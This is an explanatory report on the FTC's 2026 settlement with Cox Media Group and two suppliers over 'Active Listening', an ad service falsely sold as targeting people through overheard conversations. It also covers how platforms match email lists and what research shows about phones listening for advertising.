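# The FTC's settlement with Cox Media Group over "Active Listening" advertising

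## The case and the companies

Active Listening was an advertising service that Cox Media Group (CMG), a US owner of local television and radio stations, began selling to small businesses in 2023. CMG told buyers that the service used artificial intelligence to identify likely customers from conversations overheard by phones, televisions and smart speakers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection law, alleged that the service used no voice recordings and that buyers instead got lists of email addresses that came from data brokers, companies that collect and sell information about people they don't deal with directly. On 21 May 2026 the FTC announced settlements with CMG and with the two small marketing firms that supplied the service, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works. CMG agreed to pay $880,000 and the other two $25,000 each, $930,000 in all, to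 compensate CMG's customers. On 27 August the FTC (2026) announced that the orders were final. The companies neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

The FTC alleged deception under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. It regards the small businesses that paid for the advertising as the victims. The agency did not accuse anyone of eavesdropping because it maintains that no eavesdropping took place.

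### The three companies

CMG Media Corporation, which does business as Cox Media Group, is a Delaware corporation with its main office in Atlanta. In December 2023 it had 14 television stations in nine markets, 52 radio stations in 11 markets, a Washington news bureau and several streaming and digital platforms, according to *Active Listening* (Spangler, 2023), a report in the trade paper Variety. The private-equity firm Apollo Global Management held a majority of the company and Cox Enterprises a minority. CMG was formed when Cox Enterprises spun off its local radio, television and newspaper businesses and sold the new company to Apollo, according to ZDNET's *New report claims your phone, TV, and smart speaker are spying*. The shared name causes confusion because Cox Enterprises is also the parent of Cox Communications, a cable and internet provider that is not a party to the case.

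Active Listening belonged to CMG Local Solutions, Cox Media Group's marketing arm for local businesses. AppleInsider's *One advertiser may be able to listen in on you* listed the arm's ordinary services as targeted digital advertising, video ads, analytics and search engine optimisation, the work of raising a website's place in search results.

CMG had a white-label deal with MindSift LLC, of Nashua, New Hampshire, which let it sell the service under its own name without having built it. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* describes MindSift as a provider of marketing and data brokering services. The third company, 1010 Digital Works LLC of Mequon, Wisconsin, has a single member and owner, whom the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of 1010 Digital Works LLC* identifies as Dmitriy Shteynbuk.

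It is hard to tell how the two suppliers divided the work. The FTC's *In the Matter of MindSift LLC* alleges that MindSift worked "in concert with" 1010 Digital Works and Shteynbuk, and the agency's complaint against 1010 Digital Works is nearly identical except for the names. The FTC alleges that both firms offered Active Listening directly to small businesses as well as through CMG, and that both gave CMG wording to use with its customers. The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026) describes Shteynbuk as the head of both firms, but the complaints identify him as the owner of 1010 Digital Works only.

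### From a podcast to the final orders

As far as reporters have traced it, the story starts with "Real Business Roundtable", a podcast of advice for entrepreneurs hosted by two of MindSift's three founders. Most episodes drew fewer than 50 views on YouTube. In an October 2022 episode one of the hosts, Andy Galeshahi, said the firm had obtained its technology through a long-standing relationship with "a technology group", which he did not name. In another episode he said he opened pitches to potential clients by asking whether they had ever talked about something and then seen an ad for it. "We're the guys," he went on. "We distribute the tech." The remarks are evidence of what MindSift was telling people before CMG took up the service, but they are poor evidence of how the technology worked, because Galeshahi presented his firm as a distributor of something others had made.

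CMG began selling Active Listening in 2023, according to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation*. The company promoted the service on the Local Solutions website, and a blog post of 28 November 2023 assured readers that it was legal for phones to listen to them. The technology news site 404 Media published the first report on the service, which *We're Listening* (2023), a discussion thread on the site MetaFilter, dates to 14 December. Its reporters had read CMG's marketing pages and spoken to a marketing professional who had heard the pitch, believed it, and then got rid of every Amazon Echo speaker in the house. 404 Media reported that CMG claimed to have the capability, but that very little information existed about how anyone would gather the audio or whether the product was in use on real devices. CMG did not answer its questions.

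CMG quickly took down the blog post and related pages, which were gone by the time Variety covered the story on 15 December, though archived copies survived. 404 Media then investigated the supplier, MindSift. Its article *Company Brags About Using Smart Device Microphone Audio to Target Ads* reported the podcast remarks and passages that MindSift had just deleted from its website.

The FTC alleges that after the pages came down, CMG kept making the claims in presentations to prospective buyers "through mid-2024", some months after the December reports. In August 2024, 404 Media published the slides in *Here's the Pitch Deck for 'Active Listening' Ad Targeting* and reported that CMG had sent them to at least one company it hoped to win as a customer. The slides named Facebook, Google, Amazon and Bing as CMG's partners. After 404 Media asked Google for comment, Google removed CMG from its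 Partners Program for advertising firms.

Readers of the deck drew opposite conclusions from it. On 24 September 2024 Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wrote to the heads of CMG, Google and Meta to ask how widely such tools had been used on the public. The announcement from her office, *Blackburn Probes Big Tech Platforms After Cox Media Group Admits It Listens* (2024), treated the slides as an admission that CMG had made to investors, a description she took from the New York Post. 404 Media had described them as a sales presentation, and a boast to a possible customer is much weaker evidence than an admission to an investor would be. The software developer Simon Willison thought in September 2024 that the deck described ordinary ad targeting under a grander name. After the settlement, Willison (2026) wrote that the FTC's account appeared to confirm "pretty much" what he had guessed.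 The FTC's account is less flattering to the sellers than his, because he had supposed that they were exaggerating a working targeting platform, whereas the agency alleges that they were reselling email lists they had bought.

CMG says it has stopped using the product but has not said when. The last presentations in the FTC's complaints are from mid-2024, so the service had probably ended or was close to ending by the time the deck leaked.

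Almost two years later, on 21 May 2026, the FTC announced the three complaints and proposed settlements. Its notice on CMG appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 28 May, with comments due by 29 June, according to PolicyRisk's *Media Company Accepts FTC Consent Agreement* (2026). *FTC, CMG Settle 'Active Listening' Customer Dupe Claims*, from the broadcasting trade outlet RBR, reports that the agency received two comments. The FTC issued the final orders on 26 August and announced them the next day. As of early December 2026, that appears to be the latest public step in the case.

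### CMG's two explanations

CMG has accounted for Active Listening in public twice, and the two accounts differ.

CMG issued the first statement on 15 December 2023, the day after 404 Media's report. As printed in Cord Cutters News' *Are Phones and Smart Speakers Listening to You?*, it attributed the service to "third-party vendor products". CMG said these products used data that social media and other apps had gathered from their users and that other firms had then packaged and resold. Some of this was "advertising data based on voice", which CMG said the apps and devices collected under terms their users had accepted. CMG also said its own businesses did not "listen to any conversations" and saw only an "aggregated, anonymized and fully encrypted data set". The company regretted "any confusion". It did not explain why it had named the service "Active Listening", and MediaPost's *Cox Media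 Group Claims It Can Target Ads Based On Conversations* noted that it had not said whether the technology was in operation.

CMG denied here only that it was itself listening. It repeated its central sales claim in a milder form, attributing the listening to unnamed apps and devices further up the supply chain. The FTC alleges that this was also untrue, because no smart device sent voice data to the service and the service did not use voice data "in any manner". The agency also alleges that buyers received email addresses, which is hard to square with the word "anonymized" because an email address normally points to a particular person.

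In 2023, CMG's explanation was that third parties had supplied the data. By May 2026, its explanation no longer mentioned voice data and instead attributed the marketing claims to an outside vendor. In a statement carried by The Desk's *Cox Media to pay $880,000 to settle FTC probe* (2026), a spokesperson said that the local marketing team had relied on sales materials the vendor supplied about its own product. The spokesperson added that CMG "withdrew the materials expeditiously" and stopped using the product.

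The FTC's complaints support part of this. They allege that MindSift and 1010 Digital Works wrote sales language for CMG and drafted its replies to doubtful customers. The word "expeditiously" fits the web pages, which were gone within about a day of the first report, but not the presentations, which the FTC says continued into the middle of the following year. The FTC still charged CMG with deceiving its customers despite its reliance on a vendor, and CMG is paying nearly 95% of the money. *Cox Media fined for claiming it used AI to track consumer conversations* (Godoy, 2026) reported that MindSift and 1010 Digital Works did not immediately reply to Reuters' request for comment.

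### How the FTC settles a case

The FTC brought this case inside the agency instead of going to court. In such cases, staff in its Bureau of Consumer Protection investigate, draft a complaint and show it to the company. If the company contests the complaint, an administrative law judge at the agency hears the case, with appeals to the commissioners and then to a federal appeals court. CMG, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works settled before any hearing began. The FTC's case page for *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation* lists the matter under "Part 2 Consents", after the part of the agency's rules that governs such early settlements.

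The settlement is a contract called a consent agreement. The draft complaint is attached to it, along with a proposed consent order. A consent order is a binding FTC order whose terms the company accepts without a trial. In the FTC's *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation* agreement, CMG gave up any further procedural steps and all right to challenge the order in court. It also gave up the requirement that the FTC's decision contain findings of fact and conclusions of law, which is why the final papers contain so little about what happened.

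The agreement then goes to the commissioners. To issue a complaint, they must have "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law and consider a proceeding to be in the public interest. This is the standard for bringing a charge, and it is well below what a verdict would require. The commission, which had three vacant seats, voted 2–0 in both May and August, according to the marketing news site PPC Land in *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026).

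A yes vote at this stage is provisional. The FTC puts the papers on the public record for 30 days of comment, with a short explanatory analysis, and then reviews the agreement again. It may withdraw from the agreement or make the order final. It formally issues the complaint and the order together, only once it decides to make the order final. The complaint against CMG is therefore dated 26 August 2026, although the text had been public since May. The order takes effect when the FTC publishes it on its website. It then has the force of law for the company's future conduct, and each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088.

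The FTC's power to decide contested advertising cases in-house is in dispute. In March 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out an order the FTC had issued in-house against the software company Intuit, according to PPC Land. The ruling does not obviously apply to negotiated orders like these.

The FTC's decision in *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation* makes no findings on voice data, consent or email lists. Its only two numbered findings identify the company and state that the FTC has jurisdiction and that the proceeding is in the public interest. CMG admitted only the facts needed to establish jurisdiction. However, if the FTC ever has to sue for the money, for instance in a bankruptcy, the facts alleged in the complaint will count as true for that purpose without further proof. News reports have often used stronger language. PPC Land wrote that the FTC "found" a violation,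 and Reuters that it "fined" the companies, although the payments are meant to return money to misled buyers, not to penalize the companies.

The allegations about what CMG told its customers are the best supported, because much of the wording also appears in archived web pages and in 404 Media's reporting. The allegation that buyers received only resold email lists rests on the FTC's investigation, and the complaints reproduce no invoices, lists or technical records to support it. The companies' failure to dispute it publicly is only weak confirmation. A company may settle to avoid the cost of litigation, and none of the three had much to gain by insisting that the voice data was real, because the FTC had stated that collecting such data without adequate consent would itself have violated Section 5. However, CMG had already said in December 2023, long before the settlement, that its businesses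 did not listen to any conversations.

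## What Active Listening was said to do and what buyers received

CMG said Active Listening used overheard conversations to build a list of likely customers for a business to advertise to. The FTC's complaints concern where the addresses on the list came from and where their owners lived. The FTC does not dispute that the list existed or that an advertiser could upload it to Facebook or Google.

### From a conversation to an advertisement

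*How Voice Data Works and How You Can Use It in Your Business* (Wenokur, 2023), published on CMG's website, lists seven steps in the process. The leaked CMG slide deck, *The power of voice (and our devices’ microphones)*, has six steps and an appendix on preparation. The two versions differ in small ways but describe much the same service. CMG would have told an air-conditioning company in Orlando, for example, roughly the following.

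The company would first hand over data about its past customers, which CMG would turn into "buyer personas", or profiles of typical customers. CMG would then choose keywords that suited the company's products, using keyword data and the results of earlier ad campaigns. To measure what the advertising brought in, CMG would also put a tracking pixel, a snippet of code that reports visits, on the company's website. The company would pick a territory with a radius of 10 or 20 miles, though CMG also offered regional, state and national coverage. Wenokur urged readers to claim an "exclusive territory" before their competitors did.

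Phones, televisions and smart speakers in the territory would then supposedly pick up the keywords in ordinary talk. 404 Media printed some of CMG's examples, including a complaint about a failing air conditioner, a question about mold on the ceiling and a wish for a better mortgage rate. Spangler found others, among them "I feel like my lawyer is screwing me". MindSift went further and, according to the FTC, told prospective customers that the technology harvested "virtually all pre-purchase discussions" that touched on a client's keywords.

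The FTC alleges that CMG coached its staff to say that once a microphone caught a keyword, the speaker was "qualified by the AI algorithm" and added to a list. CMG said it would also run a "360 analysis" of each person's past behavior to predict when and where to advertise to them. CMG's deck described this as combining voice data with behavioral data (records of what people do online) to find a "ready-to-buy" audience.

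Finally, CMG would upload the list to advertising platforms. The air-conditioning company's ads would then reach the people on it through streaming television and audio, websites, video, social media, and Google and Bing search. CMG also offered "lookalike" audiences, made up of people a platform judges to be similar to those already on a list.

The sales material described the beginning and end of this process in detail but did not explain how CMG would get from a remark in somebody's kitchen to that person's email address. A smart speaker can pick up everyone in a room, including children and visitors, as well as the television, so a keyword alone would not identify a customer. 404 Media also could not establish whether the audio was supposed to come from code inside apps or from somewhere else.

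CMG's claims about speed were also inconsistent. It told businesses they would know in real time "exactly when someone is in the market" for their services. Wenokur promised a weekly roster of customers in one passage and a list "updated monthly" in another, and the deck offered data sets "pulled weekly". A monthly list would probably come too late to sell an air conditioner to a family whose unit failed in July in Orlando.

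CMG's descriptions of its data sources also do not fit together well. In the deck, CMG said it drew on "470+" sources that supplied a mixture of voice and online behavior data, and the four it named were Google, LinkedIn, Facebook and Amazon. The FTC alleges that staff told doubting customers that CMG had "570 different data sources", all supplying voice data. CMG may have added sources in between, so the difference in number matters less than the difference in what the sources were said to supply.

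Staff also told customers that "voice related behaviors" made up 40% to 50% of the behaviors the service collected, a total that CMG put at more than 1.9 trillion a day in the deck. That would be at least 760 billion to 950 billion voice-related behaviors daily, or roughly 100 for every person on Earth. CMG did not define a "behavior", so this calculation cannot show that the claim was false, but it suggests that nobody had checked the figures against each other. The FTC alleges that none of the data was voice data.

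### The price of a territory

In Cox Media Group's deck, a 10-mile territory cost $100 a day and a 20-mile territory $200 a day, or $36,500 and $73,000 over a full year. The larger territory covered four times the area for twice the price. Even the smaller one was a serious expense for the "cash-strapped but ambitious businesses" to which Wenokur recommended the service.

It is unclear whether these prices included the cost of showing the ads. Platforms such as Google and Facebook charge advertisers for clicks or views, so someone would still have to pay them to reach the people on a list. Today in Digital's *Targeted* suggested that the daily price might be an add-on for the technology, with ad placement charged separately. The deck partly supports this reading, since its pricing slide offers only "weekly data sets" for a given radius and lists no advertising costs. EMARKETER's *‘Active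 Listening’ pitch deck prompts questions about ad targeting and privacy* also tied the two prices to weekly pulls of data.

The $100 a day probably bought the list, and the client paid for the ads on top. But the same deck describes a managed campaign, with kick-off meetings, a launch and continuing maintenance, so a customer could reasonably have thought the price covered all of it. A signed contract would settle the question, but none is public.

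### How the sellers answered doubting customers

CMG's staff opened by asking "Where do you want us to listen?", a question that MindSift and 1010 Digital Works had suggested. Some customers doubted that CMG could listen at all, and the FTC's complaint reproduces several answers that CMG prepared for them.

One answer was to name well-known companies. CMG told staff to mention the "top apps", such as Alexa (Amazon's voice assistant), Google, Samsung and the restaurant-booking service OpenTable, so that customers would know the sources were "big players". On one slide of the deck, CMG also described itself as a Google Premier Partner, an early Facebook marketing partner and the first media company to partner with Amazon's advertising business.

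Those partnerships were for buying and selling ads, and they were not evidence that CMG could obtain recordings from anyone's device. *Pitch Deck Gives New Details on Company’s Plan*, published by the technology site Gizmodo after the deck leaked, reports that Amazon told the site its advertising arm had "never worked with CMG on this program". It also reports that a spokesperson for Meta, which owns Facebook, said the deck listed the company only as a general marketing partner. Both companies have an obvious interest in distancing themselves from CMG, but Meta's description of the slide is accurate.

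Staff also cited permissions as proof that the voice data existed, reminding customers that almost every app, and even new televisions, ask for access to a microphone. The answer was clever because customers could confirm it on their own phones. But apps need that access for voice messages and video calls, so the request does not show that an app records conversations, let alone sends them to a marketing company in Atlanta.

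For customers who wanted a more technical explanation, MindSift wrote a reply that CMG could pass on. The FTC quotes it at length in its complaint against MindSift, and attributes the same text to the other supplier, 1010 Digital Works, in that company's case. The reply began by saying that the platform "consumes opted-in user behaviors that are unmatched to a user" when the company acquires them. An algorithm would then use "a personal identifier, most commonly an email address" to connect behaviors from voice data captured by internet-connected devices, searches, data providers, publishers, and demand-side platforms (DSPs), which advertisers use to buy ad space automatically. The algorithm would use the connected data to predict how close each person was to making a purchase.

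The reply does not explain how MindSift would link voice data to a person, though it sounds precise. If the data arrived with an email address, it was already matched to a person, contrary to the opening assurance. If it arrived without one, MindSift needed another way to identify the speaker, which it did not describe. A customer without a background in advertising technology would have had trouble noticing this gap among the abbreviations.

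MindSift then described the product as a custom audience, a list of people that an advertiser uploads so that a platform can show them ads. This part of the reply was probably true. MindSift also offered the upload as a test of the service, writing that the customer would get "additional validation" when Facebook or Google matched the people on the list and confirmed that they had opted in. This was probably the most persuasive of the answers, because it seemed to offer independent confirmation from two large companies. Customers who tried it would very likely have seen matches, since a purchased email list would produce them too.

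### Lists bought from data brokers

The FTC alleges that Active Listening was "nothing more than consumer email list buying". Data brokers sell such lists, which contain the email addresses of people "presumed to have particular interests or demographic characteristics". The agency also alleges that CMG did not use AI to detect conversations. The FTC (2026) repeated that no eavesdropping had taken place when it replied to the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a Washington group that had asked for stricter orders against the two suppliers.

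Brokers commonly compile such lists from online registrations, purchase histories, surveys, public records such as property deeds, and data they buy from one another. They then sort people into categories that advertisers want to reach, such as new homeowners or parents of small children. Much of this sorting is inference. For example, a broker may assume that someone who has just bought a 30-year-old house will soon need a new air conditioner, and may be right often enough to sell the list. The FTC has not named the brokers behind Active Listening or described the records they used.

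Marketers have long bought lists like this, and they have some commercial value. The broker's list identifies people who are somewhat more likely than average to want an air conditioner at some point, whereas CMG claimed to identify people who had said that week that theirs was breaking down. Buyers had a reason to pay $100 a day for that timing, which the email lists could not provide.

The FTC also alleges that CMG resold the lists "at a significant markup over the cost of the data", and it makes the same allegation, in the same words, against each of the two suppliers. It is unclear from the complaints whether the agency means two markups, one when the suppliers sold a list to CMG and another when CMG sold it to a local business, or a single markup that the companies shared.

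Like the FTC's account, CMG's statement of December 2023 described resold consumer data from outside suppliers. The two accounts differ mainly on whether any of that data had ever been based on voice.

CMG still sells audience lists. CMG Local Solutions' *2026 AIM Data Elevator Pitch* (2026) advertises a service that collects signs of buying intent from more than 350 sources, builds an audience and uploads it to social media, streaming television and other platforms. The signs it lists are web activity, location, shopping behavior and the content people look at, and it does not mention microphones. The FTC has made no allegations about this product. The service resembles Active Listening without the voice data, which suggests that little of the original pitch depended on listening to conversations.

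### How a platform matches a list

Before email addresses are matched, Meta tells advertisers in its instructions, *Customer File Custom Audiences*, to remove stray spaces and put each address in lower case. The advertiser must then hash each address with SHA-256, a mathematical function that turns any text into a string of 64 characters. The same address always produces the same string, and nobody has a practical way to run the function backwards. In Meta's example, mary@example.com becomes a string beginning "f1904cf1".

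Facebook (2016) told advertisers that it hashed every user's details in advance and compared these hashes with the uploaded list. It added users whose hashes matched to the custom audience, then deleted all the uploaded hashes. Google describes a similar procedure for Customer Match, its version of the tool.

CMG repeatedly called its audience lists "encrypted", by which it may have meant hashed. Hashing protects the addresses from someone who steals or finds the file, but it does not make the people on the list anonymous to the platform, because the list is meant to let the platform recognise them.

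A match therefore shows that someone with an account has used that email address, but not how the address came to be on the list. If an advertiser uploaded the email addresses of 10,000 Americans chosen at random, Facebook would match those who had registered with the same address, just as readily as it would match people whose conversations about air conditioners had been picked up by a microphone. Facebook told advertisers in 2016 that it did not know whether the people on a list were existing customers or prospects.

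A match isn't good evidence of consent either. Advertisers themselves declare to Meta whether their data came directly from customers, from partners such as agencies or data providers, or from both. Google's *Customer Match policy* makes advertisers responsible for obtaining consent wherever the law or Google's own rules require it. MindSift wrongly assigned that responsibility to Google when it wrote that Google would "validate they are opted in". Whether tapping "accept" on an app's terms could ever count as consent to this kind of recording is a separate legal question.

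Google allows advertisers to upload only information that customers gave them directly, for instance when buying something or joining a loyalty program. It had the same rule in April 2024, while CMG was still presenting Active Listening to prospective buyers. A list bought from a data broker would seem to break this rule, as would a list drawn from overheard conversations, so whichever account of the data is true, CMG was offering to use Google in a way that Google did not permit. The FTC has not said which platforms received the lists.

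Buyers could not easily have detected the problem from their campaign results either. A tracking pixel can record that a person saw an ad and then visited the website, but not why that person was on the list. If a few people on a broker's list happened to need an air conditioner, their visits would have looked like proof that the listening worked.

### A ten-mile circle around Orlando

A local business could judge only the location part of the pitch from its own experience, since an air-conditioning company in Orlando cannot serve a household in Oregon. The FTC gives a ten-mile radius around Orlando as its example of the targeting CMG promised. It alleges that the service instead produced lists of people "from across the country, with only a fraction" living near the customer.

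The agency does not say how large the fraction was, but a rough calculation shows how much it matters. It rests on assumptions that do not come from the case: that about 1 million people live within ten miles of central Orlando, that the US population is about 340 million, and that a list contains 10,000 addresses. If the list were spread evenly over the population, the expected number of local addresses would be

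10,000 × (1 million ÷ 340 million) ≈ 29.

If 10% of the list were local, it would have 1,000 local entries. The table applies CMG's price of $100 a day to both cases and to the service as advertised. It shows the cost of a new list every seven days and every 30 days, because CMG promised weekly lists in some places and monthly updates in others.

| Where the people on the list live | Local addresses out of 10,000 | Cost per local address, weekly list ($700) | Cost per local address, monthly list ($3,000) |
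|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All within ten miles, as advertised | 10,000 | 7 cents | 30 cents |
| 10% within ten miles | 1,000 | 70 cents | $3 |
| Spread evenly over the US | 29 | about $24 | about $100 |

These figures are illustrative, not estimates of what any buyer paid. A list twice as long would halve every cost in the table, and a different estimate of Orlando's population would change the bottom row. The ratios between the rows do not depend on the list's length. A buyer whose list was 10% local paid ten times as much per useful address as the pitch implied, and a buyer with an evenly spread list paid 340 times as much.

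The cost of reaching each person would have been even higher. Some addresses would not have matched any account, and if half had failed to match, the business could have reached only about 15 of the 29 local people. Few of those would have needed an air conditioner that month. If the daily price covered only the list, as seems likely, the business would also have paid the platforms to show its ads, including any shown to people too far away to become customers.

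A business could have limited that last expense by telling the platform to show its ads only to people on the list who were also near Orlando. CMG may have intended this kind of limit, since its deck described the ads as "geo-targeted to a 10-mile radius". But if the list had few local people, few would have been left to see the ads. Google also forbids advertisers to combine a customer list with a geographic limit to aim an ad at a relatively small number of users, and it would probably refuse an audience of 15 or 29 people.

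In its complaints, the FTC alleges that the lists were not local. In its May 2026 announcement, the agency went slightly further and said that the service did not "accurately place ads in customers' desired locations", which would mean that no filter corrected the problem. The complaints contain no campaign records showing where the ads ran.

Small businesses did not need Active Listening to advertise locally. Google and Facebook both let advertisers draw a circle around a town and show ads to people inside it, without a list. An Orlando air conditioning company that did this would have reached people in Orlando, though not people known to be interested in air conditioning.

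### Sales, markup and results

Neither the FTC nor the companies have published what the lists cost, how large the markup was, how many addresses a typical list contained, how many businesses bought the service, or how much they spent on it. The FTC probably has much of this information. The Desk (2026) reports that CMG has given the agency details of its customers, which the FTC needs to send them money.

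The settlement is only weak evidence of the size of the business, because the FTC has not said that CMG's $880,000 payment equals what customers spent, and CMG may have charged some of them more or less than the prices in the deck. If customers did spend $880,000 at the lower price, they bought 8,800 days of service, equivalent to about 24 customers for a year. That would be a small operation for a company with dozens of radio and television stations.

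There is no public evidence on whether the advertising worked. Wenokur wrote in November 2023 that the return on investment was "already impressive", but gave no figures and named no satisfied customer. The FTC has published no results from the campaigns. Its case is about what CMG told businesses they were buying. Some of those businesses may have gained customers without knowing that they were using an ordinary email list.

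## Whether phones and speakers listen for advertising

Nobody has publicly shown that a company chose ads using an ordinary conversation overheard by a phone or smart speaker. But smart speakers sometimes record people who didn't mean to address them, Amazon has used people's interactions with its speakers to target ads, and some phone apps have used the microphone to detect which television programs were on. People call all of this "listening", which made CMG's claims about Active Listening easier to believe.

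### Four meanings of "listening"

A voice assistant listens all day for a wake word, such as "Hey Siri", in a process called wake-word detection. The device holds a few seconds of sound in memory while a small program scores how closely it resembles the wake word, which doesn't require transcribing anything. If there is no match, new sound overwrites the old. According to *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), a study of smart speakers, the speakers make this check before they upload audio to the company's servers.

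When the score is high enough, the device activates and starts recording. It then sends the audio to the servers to interpret the request. If someone on television says something similar to the wake word, the score can be high enough to cause a false activation, and the device still records.

An app that has the user's permission to use the microphone can record sound without a wake word. A messaging app does this to record a voice message, but an app could also misuse the permission to record a conversation in the background.

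A company can use speech to choose ads without secretly recording anyone. For example, someone who tells a smart speaker to add dog food to a shopping list has deliberately given the company that information, and may then see an ad for dog food. Active Listening, as CMG described it, would have required devices to capture conversations not addressed to them, and someone to pass the results to an outside marketing firm.

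### CMG's argument from wake words

The FTC's complaint quotes a passage from CMG's website that moves from wake words to advertising in a few sentences. CMG began by claiming that a voice-activated device must "eavesdrop around the clock" to pick up its wake word. That is roughly true, because the microphone has to stay on, but "eavesdrop" is a loaded term for checking sound against one phrase.

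CMG then wrote that devices "can't 'shut off' and ignore everything that's not 'wake words.'" The argument fails here because a wake-word detector has to process every sound but doesn't have to keep any of them, and it is designed mainly to ignore everything except the wake word.

Next, CMG asked what an iPhone does "with all that info" and answered that smart devices use "data of all kinds" to build a profile and show relevant ads. The question implies that the phone has stored the conversations, but CMG had given no reason to believe this. The answer is broadly true of web browsing and purchases, but that doesn't mean the data includes speech. Elsewhere on the site, CMG told businesses that "every casual conversation between two consumers" had become a tool for targeting customers.

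Even if phones did store conversations, CMG would still have needed Apple or another company to hand them over. The iPhone was a poor example because Apple stated in 2019 that it doesn't use the Siri data on its servers to build a marketing profile and never sells it. MediaPost pointed this out in covering CMG's claims. Apple has an interest in saying so, but later tests of Siri have not contradicted the statement.

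Others besides CMG have treated wake-word detection as recording. *Convenience vs. Control* (2026) reports on focus groups in which young people discussed voice assistants. One participant correctly said that the assistants are "always listening in order to be voice activated", but participants took this to mean that the devices could be recording their conversations all the time. Some had seen related ads after using an assistant and regarded them as proof that companies were sharing what they said.

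*Covert Surveillance in Smart Devices* (2025), a review of academic work, concludes that devices can secretly record private conversations and that some have done so in documented cases. It links this to the passive listening that wake words require. On advertising, the review cites a warning that companies "may" use always-on microphones for that purpose, which describes a risk but is not evidence that any company has done it.

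### Permissions, indicators and batteries

An app would first need microphone permission to eavesdrop. Android and iOS both ask the user before an app can record, but many people agree without much thought. *Is My Phone Listening in?* (Kröger and Raschke, 2019), a review of the arguments on both sides, cites a survey of 308 Android users in which only 17% paid attention to permissions when installing an app. No more than 3% correctly answered questions testing whether they understood the permissions.

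Microphone permissions are also common. *Panoptispy* (Pan, Ren and colleagues, 2018) examined 17,260 Android apps and found that 43.8% requested one. The permission covers any purpose and extends to third-party libraries, which are code from other companies that developers build into their apps for things like advertising and analytics. Developers may not know everything these libraries do.

Indicators make secret recording harder. Phones with Android 12 or later show an icon in the status bar when an app uses the microphone, according to *Thwart Me If You Can* (2025), a study of software for spying on partners and relatives. When Kröger and Raschke wrote, iPhones already turned the status bar red if an app recorded in the background, but some older Android versions showed nothing. Users can't see an icon when the screen is off, and researchers have found ways around some of these warnings.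 The controls also apply mainly to apps, so users have to trust Apple and Google, which write the operating systems, to follow their own rules.

Researchers have also tried to pick up speech without the microphone. A phone's motion sensors respond slightly to sound, and in 2019 apps could read them without asking permission. Android limited one of these sensors to 200 readings a second. A sensor can generally capture directly only frequencies up to half its reading rate, which here is 100 hertz. The basic pitch of the human voice runs from about 85 to 255 hertz. Higher tones still leave distorted traces in the readings, and experimenters used these to recognise a small set of chosen words. However, they played the speech through loudspeakers, and another team saw no apparent effect from live speech. *Your Camera Can Hear You* (2026) described an attack that picks up sound through the technical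 data an Android camera produces. This research matters to people who might be targets of spying, but none of it shows that advertisers use such methods.

Battery life is a more practical obstacle. *Your phone isn’t secretly listening to you for ad targeting, part 2*, an article in the mobile advertising publication Mobile Dev Memo, argues that recording and transmitting speech all day would quickly drain a phone. This is a good argument against continuous streaming, but a weaker one against something closer to wake-word detection, which phones already do all day without running out of power.

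### How much data a listening phone would send

The amount of data depends on what the phone sends. *Smartphone Audio Based Distress Detection* (2026), which describes an Android app that records its surroundings, gives a figure of about 5 MB of audio a minute, roughly what uncompressed sound takes up. An eavesdropper would compress it. Speech remains easy to understand at about 16,000 bits a second, so a phone that recorded without a break would send

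16,000 bits × 86,400 seconds ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 173 million bytes a day,

or 173 MB. The table compares this with more economical methods. It assumes four hours of talk a day near the phone at 150 words a minute, six bytes for each word of a transcript and ten bytes for each keyword.

| What the phone sends | Data per day |
|---|---:|
| Uncompressed sound, all day | 7.2 GB |
| Compressed sound, all day | 173 MB |
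| Compressed sound, only while people talk | 29 MB |
| A full transcript of the talk | about 0.2 MB |
| Fifty keywords | about 0.0005 MB |

At 173 MB a day, a phone would use about 5 GB a month. Someone with a small data plan would probably notice, but someone who watches a lot of video on home Wi-Fi might not. The company receiving the data would have a larger problem, because 100 million phones would send it about 17 million GB a day to store and analyze. Antonio García Martínez, a former Facebook product manager, considered the idea technically and economically unfeasible, partly for such reasons.

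A good objection, based on the last two rows of the table, is that a phone could transcribe speech itself and send only the useful words. It would then send very little data, and a researcher searching its traffic for audio would find none. By 2018, Pan and colleagues had noticed that two voice assistants, Hound and Robin, transcribed speech on the phone and uploaded only the text. Phones have become much more powerful since.

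This method also has drawbacks. Transcribing hours of talk takes far more processing than checking for one phrase, although checking for a few hundred valuable words would take less. An app would still need the microphone, so a recent Android phone would display the icon. Researchers could also look for the code that processes speech, since it would be on the phone, though a determined developer could disguise it or have the app download it later.

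Kröger and Raschke concluded that eavesdropping by phones for advertising was unproven, but that a sophisticated operation could have escaped detection. That was a fair conclusion from the traffic evidence alone, but researchers can also test whether speech affects the ads. They can talk about a product near one phone and not near another, then compare the ads that each one shows. Any effect should appear even if the phone's transmissions are well hidden. Some people say they have done this successfully at home, but ads vary so much from one phone to the next that a convincing test would need many phones and repeated trials.

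Willison, the software developer who doubted CMG's slides from the start, thinks the practice doesn't exist, and one of his main reasons is that no experiment has demonstrated it. This is a strong argument against a practice that affects most phone owners, because so many people suspect it and would like to prove it, but a weaker one against a small operation confined to a few obscure apps.

### Tests on phones

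Panoptispy is the largest of these phone studies, and it is now mainly of historical interest. Pan and colleagues, most of them at Northeastern University in Boston, collected 17,260 apps from Google Play and three Chinese app stores. They inspected the code of every app to see which could use the microphone or camera or capture the screen, then ran 9,100 of the apps on ten real Android phones.

On each phone, a program tapped and swiped at random for up to 16 minutes per app. The researchers decrypted the traffic and searched it for the bytes that mark the start of an audio, image or video file. To check the method, they wrote an app that uploaded files of every type they could think of, and they recovered everything except raw, uncompressed sound.

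The researchers found no app that sent out audio. They found 21 cases of apps sending images or video, and classed 12 as leaks because users would not have expected the upload or because the app sent it without encryption. The food-delivery app GoPuff, for example, recorded a video of its own screen as soon as it opened and sent it to the analytics company Appsee. The video showed the ZIP code a user had entered. Because the method could catch covert recording, the lack of audio is more informative.

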